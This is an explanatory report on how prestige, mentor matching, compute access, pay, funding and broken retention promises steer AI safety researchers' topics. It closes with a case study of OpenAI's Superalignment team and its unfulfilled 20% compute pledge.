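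The study is about the community as a whole, so it explains how a shared idea of good work spreads better than it explains which agendas benefit. More detail on that comes from Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a piece of reporting from December 2025. (Transformer is a publication about AI whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, also pays for much of the research it describes.)

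Conference papers count for less in AI safety than elsewhere in computer science. Adam Gleave, who founded the research organisation FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter before the conference. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months. Researchers therefore post preprints or write for the forum LessWrong. Its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, admits people who have won the trust of existing members, typically by posting good work on LessWrong. A job in alignment is not enough to get in. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, said that work without access to the strongest models feels less relevant to some researchers.

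All this suits research that produces a striking result within weeks and can be explained in a post. Someone who catches a new model lying can gain standing several times a year. A mathematician three years into a problem in agent foundations has little to post, and an evaluator inside a company may not be allowed to post anything. A governance researcher's best work might be a private conversation with an official.

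Checking other people's results also seems to bring little prestige. In a pilot for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Navaie coded ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. With so few papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28%, and one person did all the coding. Studies of how people behave around AI may also be neglected. An expert interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) said that the field had not yet matured enough to accept human studies as a necessary part of evaluation.

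The prestige of a research area can change quickly, as it did for mechanistic interpretability. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, which drew on 17 interviews with safety experts from 2023 and early 2024, it was one of the three directions that people were most excited about, along with evaluations and governance. Several of them also thought the field was too insular and lacked independent thought. Students wanted to do interpretability, so some academics who study language took it up to advise them. Interpretability researchers Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked in a 2024 paper quoted by Transformer that "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." By December 2025, Google DeepMind's team had given up on reverse-engineering models. A student who chose the subject for its prestige in 2023 might not have finished a doctorate by then.

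Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributed the enthusiasm to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. The early results may also simply have been interesting, and it is hard to separate the two explanations. Prestige is some evidence of good work, because researchers are often right about which of their colleagues' work is good. But a panel that hires on prestige will get people whose interests change when the field's do, and the organisation's work is likely to change with them.

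### Matching newcomers to mentors

Training programmes are a common way into AI safety, and they introduce most newcomers to one mentor's agenda. MATS offers 12 weeks of research in Berkeley or London, with a possible funded extension of 6 to 12 months, according to its *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching* reports that about 2,200 people applied to the summer 2026 cohort, which had roughly 120 places and around 100 mentors.

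Applicants first say which tracks interest them: empirical research, policy and strategy, technical governance, theory or compute infrastructure. A language model screens out those who clearly fall short and helps to score the rest. The survivors apply to the "streams" of particular mentors, and each stream ranks its own applicants. On the empirical track, the score before that last stage is:

score = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

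Relevance is 1 for applicants whose experience directly matches the streams they want, 0.85 for adjacent experience and 0.60 for distant experience. If two applicants would each get 80 out of 100 for everything else, the one with matching experience scores 80 and the one with distant experience scores 64. Even with 100 for research skills, the second applicant would reach only 70.

This is reasonable for a 12-week project, which is too short for anyone to learn a new field and produce research in it. It also favours people who already do the kind of work the mentors do. How much this skews the field depends on how many mentors work on each agenda, and MATS's analysis lists the tracks but not the number of mentors in each. An organisation that recruits heavily from MATS should ask for those numbers, because the mix of mentors largely determines who will apply in a year.

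Of the 108 applicants who accepted an offer, 66 joined one of their top three streams, including 40 who joined their first choice. Another 24 joined a stream they had ranked fourth or lower, and 18 joined one that wasn't on their list, often because they hadn't submitted a list. A MATS project on a CV is therefore only moderate evidence that the person wanted to do that research, but an interviewer can ask what else they applied for.

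### What alumni do next

The latest figures on MATS alumni don't show how many went to companies and how many to nonprofits. MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies, mostly from recent cohorts and probably from the more successful members of each. In a table covering 106 of them, about 95% are listed as working at an AI safety organisation and about 81% at a frontier lab (a company that builds the most capable models), so at least 81 people must be in both columns. The written summary gives a different share at safety organisations, 50% to 80% or more.

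*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024), an older survey with clear categories, reports replies from 72 alumni of the first four programmes, a response rate of 46%. Of these, 78% described their work as alignment or control research, employed or independent. The share among all alumni could range from about 36%, if everyone who didn't reply had left the field, to about 90%, if they had all stayed. The analysis also lists three alumni working on AI capabilities, two of them at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model.

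When MATS alumni were asked in 2025 what the programme had done for them, 32 named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Connections and references matter for an organisation's agenda because they let mentors influence hiring at places where they don't work. Alex Altair, who had been vetting applicants for a new research team called Dovetail, told Transformer that it was much easier to take on someone already known than "a random person from the internet". If a small organisation hires mostly on friends' recommendations, it will recruit people who share those friends' research agendas.

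MATS reports where its alumni work but not whether they still work on their mentor's topic. Adding one question about this to its next survey would show whether mentors set a researcher's direction for years or only for a summer.

### Protégés who leave their mentor's topic

Evidence from other sciences suggests that researchers benefit from leaving their mentor's topics. Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, linked scientists to the people who trained them. According to *What does a great mentor actually give you?* (2026), the records cover nearly 40,000 scientists and more than 1.1 million papers in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics from 1960 to 2017. Protégés of good mentors were more likely to produce celebrated research and to enter the US National Academy of Sciences. They had the greatest impact when they left their mentor's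 topics and co-wrote little of their work with the mentor.

Uzzi told Kellogg Insight that the valuable thing a mentor passes on is tacit knowledge, skill people pick up by working beside someone. The protégé then has to apply it to something new. Still, *Exaptation* (2024), a study of how mentees become independent, cites earlier work in which sharing a mentor's interests early in a career was associated with more publications, although too much involvement in the mentor's area could stifle a researcher's own identity.

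The ablest people may be the ones who strike out on their own, in which case independence is a sign of talent and does nothing by itself. A benefit from independence would be consistent with the pivot penalty, because the penalty depends on how far researchers move from their own earlier work, not from a mentor's. A student who starts a separate line of work early and sticks to it would largely avoid the penalty.

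The study gives managers a reason to keep teaching junior researchers their mentors' methods while giving them more freedom to choose their own questions. A junior interpretability researcher might spend six months on the mentor's project and then propose their own within the same mandate. The study doesn't justify letting them work outside the mandate, since a mandate is usually much wider than one mentor's topic.

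### Questions for candidates

A candidate who wants to work at a famous AI company and one who wants to do interpretability can give the same answers in an interview. Interviewers can distinguish them by asking whether they would rather do other work at the famous company or interpretability at a lesser-known organisation.

| Question | Suggests interest in the mandate | Suggests interest in the employer |
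|---|---|---|
| A less well-known group offers you this project at the same pay. What would decide it? | The plan, the data, the colleagues on the project | The name, or where the job might lead |
| We move this team to evaluations next year. What do you do? | Argues about the reasons, or looks for the same work elsewhere | Moves with the team |
| Which part of this research is tedious, and when did you last do it? | A particular task and a recent occasion | A general liking for hard work |
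| If you could never publish this, would you still want to do it? | Yes, or a reason why publication makes the work useful | Only for a better title or salary |

Candidates can guess what the panel wants to hear, particularly from the last question, but a preference among projects is harder to fake. The panel can give candidates five short project descriptions, with the names of authors, employers and models removed, and ask how they would spend the first three months. The five would include a dull project from the core of the mandate and a fashionable one outside it. The panel learns even more from a paid trial of a few days on the dull project, though people with jobs or children will find it harder to attend.

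The question about tedious work favours people who have done the research before, so a panel that relies on it will hire insiders. The panel can ask newcomers about a long, boring project they worked on in another field.

An organisation whose mandate is likely to change needs some researchers whose interest is in the employer, because they will change with the mandate. They may also be better at handling requests from other departments, but they are a poor choice to lead a core project that will take two years to show results.

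Selection probably does the most to make staff alike, so the panel should write down what the mandate requires before it reads any applications, and include someone from outside the team's largest agenda. The organisation can also fill in the table from the invented example with its own numbers each year. If the share who prefer evaluations is much higher among hires than among applicants, the panel is responsible. If the share is already high among applicants, the cause may be the advertisement or where it appeared. With eight hires a year, the figures will be rough, and a pattern will take two or three years to show.

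### How much freedom to allow

Many scientists would object to matching people to mandates. They would argue that good researchers know better than their managers which problems are ready to be solved, and work harder on problems they have chosen. Ma and colleagues' results fit this argument, as does the finding that scientists who rate their own ability very highly want more money to give up publishing. An organisation that hires only obedient researchers may finish its mandate with mediocre work.

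The argument is strongest for a funder who wants good research of any kind, and such a funder should support people and ignore mandates. It is weaker for an organisation that has promised particular research. Citations and prizes, the usual measures of better research, don't show whether anyone did the evaluations that a ministry paid for. Free choice also produces less variety than its defenders expect when researchers all read the same forums. For example, if ten researchers had chosen their projects freely in 2023, seven might well have chosen interpretability.

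Limited freedom to pursue other interests brings some of the benefit. Researchers should get time for an interest outside the mandate if they can say what they hope to learn by a given date, the organisation is unusually well placed to do the work, and nobody on the core project is waiting for them. If the interest arose the same week a famous laboratory published related work, the organisation can wait a month before giving them time for it.

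The cap needs to limit both each person's time on outside interests and the team's total time on any one topic. If each person spends 10% of their time on outside interests, a team of eight spends 9.6 person-months a year on them, a little less than one full-time post. But if all eight choose the same topic, the team has taken on a new agenda without deciding to. The organisation can limit each outside topic to, say, three person-months, after which the researchers either stop, hand the work to another group, or propose changing the mandate and explain why.

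Retention alone rarely justifies giving researchers free time for outside interests, though managers often defend it that way. A researcher who spends 20% of two years on outside interests uses 4.8 months. If replacing that researcher would take six months of work, the free time breaks even only if it cuts the chance of departure by 80 percentage points. At 10% of their time, the required cut is still 40 points, so the outside work has to have some value in itself.

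Some researchers will want to spend far more time on a new topic than the cap allows. If they have a good case for the topic, it should go to whoever can change the mandate. If their reasons are only personal, as Daniel Tan's reasons for leaving interpretability partly were, the manager can look for a transfer or help them find a job elsewhere. If the manager does neither and keeps them on the core project, they are likely to work slowly, and the slowdown won't appear in the monthly time records.

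## Weighing compute and pay as reasons to move

Some researchers would happily stay on the core project, but they may lack the compute or model access to do it properly where they are, or a company may have offered them far more money.

Some staff leave for an employer with more resources, which may have been part of the reason Lee Sharkey moved from Apollo to Goodfire. Others stay but choose projects they can afford, which is harder for a manager to notice. Suppose a nonprofit sets up a team to study how deception arises during a model's training. Training runs cost too much, so the researchers spend the year prompting a finished commercial model. Their time records will still show twelve months of deception research. A manager can detect this shift by asking everyone once a year what they would propose with ten times the compute.

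### Which safety research needs frontier models

Anthropic argued in 2023 that safety research has to be done on frontier models, the most capable of their time, and gave this as a major reason it exists. Critics call the argument an excuse to build powerful AI for profit and status, according to the forum post *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI*. Both positions are too general, because different kinds of safety research need different kinds of access.

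*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) compares 258 papers that needed a model's weights (the numbers set by training) with 137 that used closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. It sorts the work into eight uses. Five require the weights, including continuing a model's training and combining models. Two more, fine-tuning a model and examining its internals, mostly require them. The eighth is prompting, which anyone can do through a website, and it accounts for almost all the work in the closed-model papers. Some of those researchers may only have wanted to prompt, so the comparison doesn't show how many would have done something else with better access.

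Most of the open models in the study were small enough to run on one GPU (the chip used for most AI computing) or a small cluster. An outside group can therefore do a lot of interpretability research without a company's help. The table applies these findings to the main safety agendas.

| Research | Access it needs |
|---|---|
| Agent foundations and most AI governance | Little or none |
| Developing interpretability methods | An open model and a few GPUs |
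| Studying how further training changes behaviour | An open model, with more GPUs for larger models |
| Testing how a released model behaves | Prompting |
| Testing a model for dangerous capabilities before release | The unreleased model, preferably without its safeguards |
| Examining the internals of the newest closed models | Access from the company that built them |

The interpretability work in the last row may require a job at a frontier company, but the work in the second row does not. Results on small models may not hold for large ones, though, so a group that works only on open models needs someone with better access to check its main findings.

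### How large the gap is

David Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study state-of-the-art models. The same article reported that access also varies within companies, and that some employees have little more than academics do. A candidate should therefore ask how much compute the team received last quarter and which models its members can examine, since the company's total compute is a poor guide to either.

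The gap in hardware between universities and industry is real, however. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Industry produced nearly 90% of that year's notable AI models, and the research group Epoch AI identified none from universities. The United States has tried to narrow the gap with a shared national AI resource, whose pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. But shared resources are used unevenly, and from 2014 to 2023 researchers at the most research-intensive American universities used roughly three quarters of the computing time on the country's shared systems.

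Extra compute seems to increase a paper's influence less than one might expect. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, extracted the hardware details reported in 13,921 papers from three language-processing conferences. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the 20% of papers with the most powerful hardware accounted for at least 84% of the total computing capability but at most 32% of the citations. After adjustments, a paper with ten times the computing capability of another ranked about 3.5 percentile points higher in citations.

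Compute may still affect which project a researcher chooses. The team ranked each paper against others on the same topic from the same year, so the 3.5 points leave out any effect of compute on the choice of topic. Papers on AI agents and code models reported far more hardware than papers on syntax or sentiment. Someone who gave up on agents for lack of GPUs and wrote a good paper on syntax would count as evidence that compute hardly matters. Only 38.5% of the papers reported their hardware fully, and the measure covers the chips available, not how long anyone used them.

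Chen and colleagues also found more capability in papers with industry authors. By contrast, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, found no strong relation between computing resources and whether the work was academic or industrial. Both studies cover published research, so they miss research that companies don't publish.

### Access to the models themselves

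Money can't always buy the missing resource. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from mid-2026, gives five reasons why outsiders may have worse models than a company's own staff:

- the company never releases its best model;
- it releases the model months after its staff start using it;
- safeguards block requests that staff could make;
- the price or usage limits are prohibitive;
- outsiders can't train the model further for their own tasks.

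The post focuses on using models to speed up research. One commenter pointed out that studying a model requires other kinds of access, such as fine-tuning it and inspecting its internals, and considered this about as important. The commenter also warned that even inside the leading company, access might shrink to a small group of employees.

Safeguards were already affecting some outside researchers' work. One commenter reported that cybersecurity restrictions had become a huge problem for AI control research. Evaluators' access varied by model. OpenAI had let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, test GPT-5.6 Sol before release without the usual restrictions, while Apollo could not use Anthropic's Fable without its limits on AI research. Such arrangements can change within weeks, so a group should check what it can currently use before planning a year's work.

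*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes a way to specify such arrangements. It classifies access by what evaluators may do with the model, what the company tells them about it and how much time they get, and it matches its access levels to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A research group could put the same three items in its agreement with a company. Specifying the time matters because two days and two months with an unreleased model both count as pre-release access.

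### Salaries and the competition of 2026

Universities are furthest behind on pay. The average stipend for a computer science doctorate is roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI, according to Transformer. That compares students with qualified staff, so it overstates the gap for a senior academic. For a nonprofit or a government institute, it is more useful to compare its own pay scale with the salaries companies advertise for the same job at the same seniority. Company shares need to be counted separately from salary, because their value could multiply or disappear before an employee can sell them.

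Competition for the best-known researchers was intense in 2026. In June, Noam Shazeer left Google DeepMind for OpenAI, although Google had earlier paid more than $2 billion to bring in Shazeer and part of a start-up's team. Two days later John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures, announced that he was moving from Google DeepMind to Anthropic. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* listed money, compute, a company's prospects and trust in its leaders as reasons for such moves.

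High pay doesn't guarantee that people stay. Meta spent heavily to attract researchers and quickly lost several of them, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. The same report describes researchers who want to earn as much as possible before AI automates more of their work. It also cites one unnamed source who said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had expressed concern about people joining for the money rather than the mission. These accounts are about a few stars, mostly people who build models, so they are a poor guide to what an ordinary safety researcher would do.

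For *Matching or Clashing* (2025), Dreier, Goethner and Lawson asked 469 scientists in the German state of Thuringia whether they intended to move to a private company and whether one had offered them a job, then looked up where they worked three and a half years later. By then, 54 had moved to industry. An intention to leave was the strongest predictor of a move, and an offer strengthened its effect. Scientists who had received an offer but did not intend to leave were the least likely to go.

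If this holds for AI safety, a manager learns more from asking who is thinking of leaving, and why, than from tracking who has received offers. Dissatisfied scientists in Thuringia were more likely to want to leave, so a better project or a permanent contract might persuade them to stay. But offers there before 2020 were presumably much smaller than those from AI companies in 2026, and a large enough offer could persuade even someone who was quite content to leave.

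### Whether scientists accept less pay for freedom

Nonprofits and universities often hope to make up for low salaries with freedom. The classic evidence that this can work is Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), a study of biologists looking for permanent jobs after their first postdoctoral post.

A simple comparison of salaries would be misleading, because the most able scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom. In an invented example, Ana has two offers, $150,000 from a firm that forbids publishing and $125,000 from one that allows it. Ben, who is less sought after, has offers of $100,000 and $83,000 on the same terms. Ana takes the $125,000 job that allows publishing, and Ben takes the $100,000 job that forbids it. Anyone who compares only the jobs they accepted will conclude that freedom comes with higher pay, even though both were offered about 17% less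 for the job that allowed publishing.

Stern therefore compared different offers to the same person, using 164 offers to 66 people. Williams (2015), in *Scientific workforce*, a set of lecture notes, puts the resulting discount at science-oriented firms at about 20%. When Stern compared salaries across people without this adjustment, the discount vanished. (The 25% that people often quote comes from a 1999 draft.)

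Stern's model allows for an effect in the other direction. Firms may become more productive by letting staff do science, and staff may bargain for part of the gain:

difference in pay = ability × (φ × productivity gain − value of freedom)

Here φ is the share of the gain that the researcher captures. If scientists value freedom more than their share of the gain, the difference is negative, meaning that they accept lower pay in exchange for freedom. This seems to have been true of the biologists Stern studied.

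The sample was small. The result also does not prove that scientists love science for its own sake, because some may want to publish mainly to help their careers.

The survey by Sauermann and Roach qualified the finding further. Many doctoral candidates would have given up publishing without asking for extra pay, and those who thought themselves very able or had trained at top institutions were more expensive to hire even when the job allowed publishing. A nonprofit can't assume that offering the freedom to publish will let it hire the best people cheaply.

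Companies can also offer freedom, but usually less of it. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff checked papers closely for unflattering implications, and that people avoided projects they did not expect to be allowed to publish. Someone who moves to a company for its compute may therefore find that the project they wanted it for is not worth starting there.

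A model by the economists Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, which Williams also explains, suggests that paying for control over what scientists work on makes more sense late in a project than early. Suppose a drug worth $10 billion has to pass ten stages, each with a 50% chance of success. At the last stage, having scientists work on the right task is worth $5 billion, so the firm should pay whatever salaries that takes. At the first stage, the project's expected value is only about $10 million ($10 billion × 0.5¹⁰), so it may be better to let scientists follow their own ideas for less pay.

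Pre-launch testing resembles the last stage, since the employer needs particular work by a particular date. Much agent foundations research resembles the first stage. An organisation can probably offer lower pay and more freedom for open-ended theory, but if it tells evaluators what to test, it should expect to pay them closer to what companies pay.

### What it costs a funder to change a scientist's topic

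Funders often assume that researchers will change topics for money. Myers (2020) tested this in *The Elasticity of Science*, using data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Scientists propose their own topics for many NIH grants, but the agency also issues calls for research on narrow subjects, such as childhood brain tumours. The calls in the study typically set aside $2 million to $3 million each.

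Myers examined about 140,000 scientists who could have answered these calls, which gave 20.2 million scientist-call pairs. On average, a scientist applied to about one call in 1,800. To see what made an application more likely, Myers compared the effect of the money available with the effect of how far the call's topic was from the scientist's earlier publications.

The distance measure came from an algorithm that finds related medical papers. In simplified form:

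similarity = sum over all topics of (weight in document A × weight in document B)

weight = prominence of the topic in the document ÷ √(how common the topic is overall)

Sharing a rare topic therefore makes two documents more similar than sharing a common one. A shared topic found in 1% of papers adds 25 times as much to their similarity as an equally prominent one found in 25% of papers.

Myers illustrated the scale with a team that has just tested a Zika vaccine on rhesus monkeys. A trial of a dengue vaccine on the same species would be a fairly close next project. A DNA vaccine against a monkey virus related to HIV, also in rhesus monkeys, would be one standard deviation further away. Myers estimates that scientists would need about four times as much expected NIH funding to make that shift willingly, even though most outsiders would consider it very small.

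Expected funding is the size of a grant multiplied by the chance of winning it, so a 20% chance of $500,000 is worth $100,000. To attract the same scientist to the more distant project, a funder would have to offer expected funding of $400,000, such as a 40% chance of $1 million.

Large calls also attract more rivals, which could make scientists look less interested in money than they are. Myers adjusted for this by estimating how many competitors each scientist would expect, based on how closely other scientists' work matched the call. In one version of the analysis, the adjustment raised the estimated effect of money by about 70%, but similarity still mattered about four times as much. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that the effect of being among the closest 1% of scientists to a call was roughly 100 times that of being at the 80th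 percentile.

The change of topic didn't last either. Myers compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the subject of the call. *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, which Myers wrote the year before the published article, reports that both differences faded after four to five years. However, the published article found that the scientists who pursued the calls may have been more productive, possibly by enough to outweigh the extra cost.

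The fourfold figure probably overstates the cost of moving an AI safety researcher to a new topic. A single piece of biomedical equipment can cost over $100,000, while someone who moves from interpretability to evaluations can keep the same laptop and rent the same GPUs. NIH staff also told Myers that they used calls to fill gaps in their portfolio, so some scientists may not have applied because they found the subjects dull.

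Researchers describe funders as very influential. In *How Competition for Funding Impacts Scientific Practice*, scientists in several countries said that colleagues tailor their topics and methods to what they expect will get funding. Some write a large proposal for the income and spend a small part of it on the basic research they care about. This fits Myers's results, because rewriting a proposal takes much less work than changing a research programme. A funder that reads only applications will overestimate how far its calls have moved the field.

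Funders may have more effect by choosing whom to support. Transformer reported in December 2025 that Coefficient Giving alone had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. If a funder that size prefers evaluations, it can pay for evaluators and for programmes that train new ones without persuading any interpretability researcher to switch. The interpretability researchers would then have to look for money elsewhere.

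### Choosing what to pay for

An organisation that is losing staff or projects for lack of resources has four main options. Each makes it dependent on someone.

| Option | Whom the organisation then depends on |
|---|---|
| Match company pay | Donors who fund the raises, and companies whose next offers set the next raise |
| Buy compute | Donors who renew the budget, and cloud providers who set the price |
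| Share access with a company | The company, which can restrict or withdraw it |
| Narrow the mandate to what it can afford | Developers who keep releasing open models |

Suppose a nonprofit has $3 million a year and spends $1 million on compute and $250,000 on each of eight researchers. A company offers all eight twice as much. If the nonprofit matches the offers and keeps its compute, it can afford only four researchers. Matching pay for just two who would otherwise leave costs an extra $500,000 a year, half the compute budget, and the other six will probably find out. Matching an offer makes most sense when someone hard to replace wants to continue the mandated work and says that money is the only obstacle.

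Buying compute is the better choice if staff keep shelving good projects for lack of it and an open model would be good enough for the work. The organisation should first ask for the cheapest experiment that could show whether a project works. After the purchase, it should also monitor how the compute is used, because a team with a large block of prepaid GPU time may start looking for experiments to fill it.

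Work on unreleased models often requires a company's help, and outside researchers disagree about how far to accommodate the companies. In the comments on *Model access for third-parties*, one person argued that METR had good reason not to disclose special access, because companies would otherwise face requests from everyone else. Another replied that safety groups were making the companies' arguments for them. An evaluator who relies on one company's goodwill could hold back criticism without being asked to. Access to models from two or more companies reduces this risk, as does a written right to publish findings and to state what access the evaluators had. A team inside a company depends on that company even more, because the company decides whether to deliver any share of compute, such as the 20% OpenAI once pledged to a safety team.

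Biologists faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when the chemical company DuPont controlled the use of a patented mouse bred to develop cancer. Its licence claimed rights over later discoveries and a say over articles. In 1999 the NIH negotiated a simpler licence. Research building on the affected mice then increased, and more of it came from newcomers and covered new subjects, according to a study Azoulay summarises in *Open Science as an Economic Institution*. The annual number of citing papers with new keywords rose by about 26%, while the number with old keywords showed no clear change. A funder or a group of nonprofits that negotiates standard terms for everyone could achieve more than organisations asking for favours separately.

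Narrowing the mandate costs the least and can be a respectable choice. A team that can't study deception in frontier models might study how well methods for detecting it transfer between open models of different sizes. Its leaders should announce the change, so that it counts as a revision of the mandate, and say what would make them widen it again, such as a compute grant above a stated size or a company's agreement to test the method on its newest model.

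## Making retention promises that can be kept

An employer that can't match a rival's pay can still promise a researcher a share of the compute, freedom to publish, a choice of topic or that the organisation will stick to its mission. Managers can make these promises without spending anything at the time, so they make a lot of them. Such promises can also help keep a team on its mandate. Interpretability researchers with a guaranteed block of GPUs can carry on with their research when a launch manager asks for testers. If the GPUs never arrive, the researchers may leave or take up whatever work they can do without them.

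### How employees react to broken promises

*Serving the cause when my organization does not* (Deng, Coyle-Shapiro and colleagues, 2022) points out that a psychological contract, the set of promises an employee believes the employer has made, exists only in the employee's mind. An employer can therefore break it while honouring every written term. If a recruiter mentions that the team has always had plenty of GPUs, the candidate may take this as a promise even though the recruiter meant only to describe the team.

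A breach is the employee's judgement that the employer has failed to deliver, and a violation is the anger and sense of betrayal that may follow. A researcher who expected 400 GPUs and got 300 has noticed a breach. The researcher will probably just be annoyed if a data centre flooded, but could feel betrayed if the missing GPUs went to a product demonstration and nobody mentioned it. A manager can't always prevent a breach, but an early and honest explanation may keep it from becoming a violation.

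Employees often report broken promises. Robinson and Rousseau (1994), in *Violating the psychological contract*, surveyed 128 management graduates just after employers had recruited them and again two years later. By then 54.8% said that their employer had broken its promises. These graduates were more likely to have left, and they reported less trust in the employer, less satisfaction and less intention to stay. (Robinson and Rousseau called any broken promise a violation, so their figure counts breaches, whether or not anyone was angry.)

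The sample is small, so the true share among similar graduates could be anywhere from about 46% to 63%. It's also unclear how much of the distrust came from the broken promises, because people who have fallen out with an employer have more reason than contented colleagues to remember what they were promised.

Later research on many more people had similar findings. Deng and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, by Zhao and others in 2007 and by Jayaweera and others in 2020. Both link broken promises about things like pay, careers and job security to poor performance, withdrawal from work and rule-breaking. The usual explanation is that employees who feel cheated give less in return.

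Thompson and Bunderson (2003) argued in *Violations of principle* that an employer can also owe its staff commitment to a cause, which they called "ideological currency". For example, a doctor may work at a public hospital partly because it has promised to improve people's health. If the hospital starts to put income first, the doctor can feel that it has broken its side of the bargain, even though patients bear the loss and the doctor's salary stays the same. Many people who join AI safety organisations presumably have a similar bargain with their employer. For them, mission drift is itself a broken promise, even if they get all the pay and compute they expected.

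Employees have less reason to retaliate by slacking off when their employer fails to live up to its cause, because slacking off hurts the cause as well as the employer. Deng and colleagues studied how doctors and nurses at a large public hospital in China responded to this kind of failure. They first asked staff how far the hospital had failed to live up to its cause. Three to four weeks later they asked how much staff dwelt on the failure, and after a similar gap, how much they had been thinking about their own core values. Supervisors then rated their behaviour. Staff who saw a larger failure dwelt on it more. Those who dwelt on it more tended to reflect more on their values, and those who reflected more tended to do more for patients than the job required and to work harder at their own skills. The pattern was stronger among staff who identified closely with their profession.

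The final data covered 362 staff, fewer than half of the 771 who received the first questionnaire, and anyone who had resigned over the hospital's conduct would be missing. The study also lasted only about two months, so the extra effort may have preceded exhaustion. A researcher whose project has lost its GPUs has fewer ways to compensate than a nurse, who can do more for a patient without asking anyone. The finding still matters to managers because it means that hard work is poor evidence that staff are content with a change of mission.

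### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, who had led the earlier alignment team. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) reports that Leike called this "not a small amount" and wrote that most of the earlier team had joined the new one.

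The fullest account of what followed is Kahn's (2024) Fortune article, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, which drew on about six people familiar with the Superalignment team's work. All of them said the team never received close to 20%. Its compute came from OpenAI's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, but senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a less powerful model controlled a more powerful one, but one source said the shortage of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas.

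The team had also lost its sponsor, Sutskever, by then. In November 2023, as a member of OpenAI's board, he had voted to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. According to the sources, nobody else on the team had enough influence to win arguments over compute. Five of them said the shortage got worse after the attempt to remove Altman. Another disputed this and said the team had been short of compute from the start.

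The difference matters to anyone considering a similar promise. If the five are right, the pledge relied on Sutskever's standing, and a written entitlement might have outlasted him. If the other source is right, his support was never enough, and the company had announced a quantity without setting up any way to deliver it. Both accounts could be partly true, since the allocation could have been inadequate from the start and then worsened. Records of each quarter's allocation and each refused request would settle it, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have published any.

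Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, and Leike resigned within days. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports that he also described a long-running disagreement with OpenAI's leaders over the company's core priorities. More compute might therefore not have kept him. OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining staff that it was closing the team and moving them to other work in the company.

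Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that they were grateful to Leike and that safety work had to keep increasing to match each new model. According to Kahn's summary, they wanted much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories about how to make future ones safe. They argued that evidence from real systems could help guide later work. This is a respectable argument for revising a mandate, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar one the following year. But Altman and Brockman made it after Leike's team had closed, so it doesn't explain why managers had refused that team's requests over the previous ten months.

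Kahn's sources were anonymous, some may have had a grievance, and none said what share the team received. But Leike said much the same in public, and OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune's request for comment.

### What the 20% could mean

One source said OpenAI had never made clear how to calculate the 20%. Suppose the company had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023. If it meant to set aside a fifth of this every year, the team would get 20 units a year. If it meant 20 units in total over four years, the team might get 5 a year, or 1 in each of the first three years and 17 in the fourth. The team could therefore get 20, 5 or 1 units in its first year, and OpenAI could claim to have kept its promise in each case.

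The company's total compute would also grow. The table assumes that it doubles every year, from 100 units to 800, and gives the team's share of each year's total in brackets.

| Year | Company's total | 20 units every year | 5 units a year | 1, 1, 1 and 17 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 (20%) | 5 (5%) | 1 (1%) |
| 2 | 200 | 20 (10%) | 5 (2.5%) | 1 (0.5%) |
| 3 | 400 | 20 (5%) | 5 (1.25%) | 1 (0.25%) |
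| 4 | 800 | 20 (2.5%) | 5 (0.6%) | 17 (2.1%) |

Even on the most generous of these readings, the team ends up with 2.5% of the company's compute. A researcher who took "20% of compute" to mean a fifth of whatever the company had each year would have expected 300 units over the four years (20 + 40 + 80 + 160), fifteen times the 20 units the company could argue it had promised. Also, if the company delivers most of the compute at the end, a team with 1 unit a year may have nobody left by the time the 17 units arrive.

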